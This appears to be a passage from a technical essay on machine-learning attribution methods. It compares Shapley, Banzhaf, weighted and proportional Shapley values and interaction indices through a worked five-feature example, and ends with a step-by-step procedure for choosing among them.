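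With 100 features, there are too many sets to evaluate, so an analyst might average m randomly drawn marginal contributions instead. If every draw uses fresh model runs, the errors in v add a variance of 2s²/m under either rule, and the Banzhaf value loses this advantage. It still has a practical advantage, which is that the same runs can be used for all 100 features. When each feature is present in half of the random masks, feature i's Banzhaf value can be estimated as the average output of the masks with i minus the average output of the masks without i.

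### Robust rankings and the value of training data

Noise is a particular problem when valuing training data, because training the same model twice can give different results. In 2023, Wang and Jia proposed using the Banzhaf value for this purpose, under the name Data Banzhaf, and supported the choice with a theorem about how much error a ranking can withstand.

The reasoning starts from the difference between the attributions of two players i and j. This difference is a weighted sum of v(S ∪ i) − v(S ∪ j) over all sets S that contain neither. The weight for a set of size s is w_s + w_(s+1), and over all these sets the weights sum to 1. Suppose i leads j by τ on average at every set size. Every semivalue then puts i ahead of j by τ. Now let errors of any pattern enter v, and measure their size by the square root of the sum of their squares. The smallest error that can wipe out the lead is

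τ / √(2 Σ (w_s + w_(s+1))²), where the sum runs over all S without i and j.

As before, equal weights minimize the sum of squares, so no semivalue can withstand a larger error than the Banzhaf value. The table gives the results for ten players.

| Rule | Variance of one attribution | Smallest error that can wipe out a lead of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.0039s² | 11.3τ |
| Shapley | 0.046s² | 4.1τ |
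| Weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.9) | 0.34s² | 1.6τ |
| Leave-one-out | 2s² | 0.7τ |

The theorem assumes that i leads at every set size, in which case all semivalues agree on the order, so it does not help where they disagree. In the five-feature model, Shapley and Banzhaf rank features 1 and 3 in opposite orders even without noise, and robustness to noise is no reason to prefer either ranking.

The choice of v can matter more than the choice among semivalues. Diehl and Wilson argue that data valuation with any semivalue is arbitrary and open to manipulation, because analysts have so much freedom in defining model performance. They can transform the score, weigh false positives against false negatives in different ways, or decide how to handle training sets too small to train on. Each of these choices can shift credit between examples without changing the model the analyst ends up using. Someone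 who wants to favour certain data providers can search for the defensible definition that gives those providers the most credit, and Diehl and Wilson show that this search can take little effort.

One of their examples is an ordinary regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution on a set of fewer than 100 records, so the analyst must invent a value for such a set, perhaps by using a different kind of regression or treating the model as untrained. They also found that *opendataval*, a data valuation package, ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default.

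Discounting small sets helps with this one problem. Shapley gives 10 per cent of the weight to a record's contributions to sets of fewer than 100 other records. Banzhaf gives those sets practically no weight, because its set sizes average about 500 records with a standard deviation of 16. But a dispute over how to weigh false positives affects sets of every size, and no semivalue can settle it.

Diehl and Wilson also distinguish uses that depend on the amounts, such as paying contributors in proportion to their value, from uses that depend only on the ranking, such as crediting the top contributors or discarding the worst tenth of a dataset. This distinction bears on whether the values need to add up to a total. They note that many researchers have reconsidered the need for efficiency in data valuation because a model's accuracy is not a sum of money.

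### Unequal shares

A rule can divide an interaction term a(T) unequally among the features in T and still preserve the total. It gives each feature i in each set T a nonnegative weight λᵢ(T), and the weights for each set sum to 1. Feature i then gets the sum of λᵢ(T)·a(T) over the sets that contain it. The Harsanyi set is the set of all attributions that can be produced this way.

For the five-feature model, this set is large. Feature 1 can get anything from 3 to 5, feature 2 anything from 0 to 22, and each of the others anything from 0 to 20, as long as they all add up to 25. Dehez recounts a theorem that if no term of order two or more is negative, the Harsanyi set consists of exactly those divisions of the total that give every group of features at least what the group produces by itself. Requiring a division to meet that condition therefore does not narrow the choice here.

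The Shapley value is the only semivalue that lies in the Harsanyi set for every model. Every division in that set keeps the total, and the only semivalue that always does so is the one that gives each feature in a k-feature term a share of 1/k. A rule that keeps the total but divides terms differently from Shapley must give up symmetry or linearity, or let the shares depend on something outside the model.

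Weighted Shapley values use the last option. Each feature has a fixed positive weight, and the features in a term split the term in proportion to their weights. If feature 2 of the five-feature model has a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 1, feature 2 gets two thirds of the pair term and two fifths of the four-way term. The attributions for features 1 to 5 are then 3.67, 9.33, 4, 4 and 4.

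An analyst could weight each feature by the number of words merged into it. "New York" would then have a weight of 2 and get two thirds of a term it forms with "subway", just as "New" and "York" together get two thirds of a term containing all three words. But if the original term contains only "York" and "subway", "York" gets half before the merger and "New York" gets two thirds afterwards. These weights fix the problem only for terms that contain all the merged words.

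Raising a feature's weight can also lower its attribution, as Dehez notes, because some dividends are negative. In the earlier example with age and date of birth, each feature alone raises the output by 4, and the pair has a dividend of −4. With equal weights, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If the analyst triples the weight of age, age gets three quarters of the −4, and its attribution falls to 4 − 3 = 1.

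The model's own values can also set the shares, as in proportional Shapley values, which divide each term in proportion to the absolute values |v(i)| of its members. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, apply them to conformal prediction, which gives each prediction an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The attributions show how much each feature widens or narrows the interval. They suggest computing the ordinary Shapley values too. If the two rankings agree, the choice of shares has little influence, and if they don't, the case should be examined more closely.

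Proportional shares work badly for pure interactions. In the five-feature model, v(2), v(3), v(4) and v(5) are all zero, so the shares of the four-way term are 0/0 and the rule needs an extra convention to divide it. When the separate effects are small but not zero, they determine the split of a much larger joint term. For example, if two features produce 0.1 and 0.3 alone and have a joint term of 20, they get 5 and 15 of it. A small error in either separate effect could then shift several points from one feature to the other.

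Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, look at how an interaction builds up between the baseline and the input. They explain counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have led to a different outcome, such as a version of a refused loan application that the bank would have accepted. They split each feature's move from its old value to its new one into small steps and treat every step as a player. For each interaction term, they compute the steps' Shapley values and add them up by feature. With one step per feature, this gives equal shares.

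In the model x₁²x₂, when both features move from 0 to 1, the only nonzero dividend is their interaction, which equals 1. Equal division gives each feature 0.5. If each feature's move is split into two equal steps, feature 1 gets 0.583 and feature 2 gets 0.417. As the number of steps grows, the shares approach 2/3 and 1/3.

Belahcen and Mussard's formula can give less credit to a feature that enables an interaction early in the move, although they argue that such a feature deserves more. In the model √x₁ · x₂, √x₁ reaches half its final value after only a quarter of feature 1's move. But feature 1's share approaches 1/3, because x₂ is still small while √x₁ is rising fastest.

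The method also needs the values between a feature's old value and its new one to be meaningful. For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard instead mix the model's outputs at the old and new values in proportion to the distance moved. If every feature in a term is categorical, the term then grows as a simple product and the shares are equal again. The same would be true of words that are either present or masked. Belahcen and Mussard report that, on a dataset of German loan applications, the new shares changed the priority ranking of the features in 12.3 per cent of cases.

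### Reporting interactions without dividing them among features

An analyst can also list the interactions without dividing them among features. A complete list of dividends is exact but may be very long, so most methods report scores only for single features and pairs, and incorporate the larger terms into those scores. The table below gives each pair score as a fraction of a k-feature term, and the other columns show the results for the term of 20 in the five-feature model.

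| Index | Fraction for each pair | Each of the 6 pairs | Each of the 4 features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(k − 1) | 6.67 | 5 | 60 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(k−2) | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/[k(k − 1)] | 3.33 | 0 | 20 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/[k(k + 1)] | 6 | −4 | 20 |
| k-SII | 1/(k − 1) | 6.67 | −5 | 20 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average how much one feature's presence changes the marginal contribution of another. They use the same kinds of average as the Shapley and Banzhaf values, and equal those values for single features. The scores for features and pairs overlap, so adding them together would count some effects more than once.

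The scores from the other three indices add up to the total. Shapley-Taylor leaves the dividends of single features unchanged and divides every term above order two equally among its pairs. Faith-Shap scores are the coefficients of Tsai and colleagues' fit with pair terms when the fit uses the Shapley value's weights. k-SII keeps the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and adjusts the single-feature scores so that together they add up to the total.

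If only three of the four features are present, the four-way term contributes nothing. The Shapley values would predict 15, Shapley-Taylor predicts 3 × 3.33 = 10, and Faith-Shap predicts 3 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 6. Faith-Shap is closest to zero, but it gives each feature a score of −4. None of the features ever lowers the output, so it would be a mistake to read the −4 as an effect of feature 3.

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, defend the Banzhaf interaction index because the interaction scores of two features add up when the features are merged, just as their Banzhaf values do. In the five-feature model, merging features 4 and 5 turns the four-way term into a three-way one. Feature 3's Banzhaf interaction score with the merged feature is then 10, the sum of its earlier scores with features 4 and 5, which were 5 each. The Shapley interaction index also gives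 10 after the merger, but its earlier scores add up to 13.33.

Patel and colleagues also object to Shapley-Taylor because a pair's score can stay at zero however strong the interaction is. For the product c·x₁x₂x₃, reported up to order three, each pair gets 0 and the triple gets the full c. This objection is weaker than the one about merging, since those scores describe the product exactly.

Tsai and colleagues have a better case against Shapley-Taylor. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so all 11 together produce 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5. One person alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0. It must then spread the 5.5 over the 55 pairs, which gives each pair +0.1, even though friction between pairs reduces the output. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair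 −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the example.

A plain list of dividends would be even less helpful here. The output follows a simple formula with single and pair terms, except that anyone working alone produces 0 instead of 1. With this exception, every pair has a dividend of 1.9, every triple −3, every set of four +4, and so on through to −11 for the whole group. Of the 2,047 non-empty sets, 2,036 have a non-zero dividend.

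Zheng and colleagues offer a simpler score for analysts interested in one particular group of features. For each term that contains the whole group, the group gets a share equal to its size divided by the number of features in the term. Features 2 and 3 together get half of the four-way term, or 10. Overlapping groups get credit for the same points, so this score suits a group chosen in advance better than a ranking of all groups.

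### How much fidelity each order adds

Muschalik and colleagues used a weighted R² to measure how well explanations of different orders reproduce a model's outputs on all masked inputs. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative score means the explanation does worse than a constant. Shapley values alone scored 0.66 and 0.36 for explanations of single predictions by two models, −1.62 for a model's loss, and −0.08 for the value of different parts of a training set. Adding pairs greatly improved the match, but when interactions among many players dominated, explanations needed higher orders to stay accurate. With a single artificial interaction, Shapley values alone scored 0.11 when it involved four players and −0.57 when it involved eight.

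Faith-Shap optimises this measure directly, so it improves with every added order, while Shapley-Taylor and k-SII may not. Muschalik and colleagues still recommend k-SII as a good default, but warn that showing many interactions can overload readers and lead them to misinterpret the model.

For the five-feature model, we can compute what each order adds when all masks count equally. The best fits, which correspond to the Banzhaf value and its extensions, give these results:

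| Highest order in the fit | Coefficients, with the constant | Variation reproduced | Prediction for the full input (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 40% | 10.75 |
| 2 | 16 | 73% | 18.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 95% | 23.75 |
| 4 | 31 | 100% | 25 |

Adding pairs explains more than half of the variation that was left unexplained without them, but the fit, now with 16 coefficients, still misses a quarter of the full output. Three dividends describe the same model exactly. In the example with 11 people, however, a fit with pairs is almost exact and the dividends are useless. The better report describes the model with fewer terms, and an analyst has to try both to find out which one does.

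### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question. To learn what the output would lose without a feature, use leave-one-out. To learn what a feature does when inputs are incomplete, use the weighted Banzhaf value and take q from the data. If the question is how this output came about, continue with the next steps.

2. Find out how much of the output comes from each order. Plot the average output against the fraction of features present, and compute the sum of the dividends for each order if there are few enough features. If the terms above order two are negligible, Shapley and Banzhaf give nearly the same numbers. If a few large terms account for the output, list them undivided. If the terms are numerous and alternate in sign, try swapping the input with the baseline, or a fit with pairs.

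3. Estimate the noise by running the model several times on the same masked inputs. Spend extra runs on the empty set, the full set, and the sets with one feature present or one missing if the rule is Shapley's. Ignore differences between features that are no larger than the noise.

4. Decide whether the numbers must add up. If they must, use equal shares, unless there is a reason from outside the model for unequal ones, and fix the weights before looking at the results. If only a ranking matters and the noise is large, the Banzhaf value is a good choice as long as the large terms are of low order.

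For the five-feature model, the procedure produces a three-line report: 3 points from feature 1 alone, 2 from features 1 and 2 together, and 20 that appear only when features 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all present. If a form allows only one number per feature, the entries are 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5, with a note that 20 of the 25 points disappear if any one of the last four features is missing.
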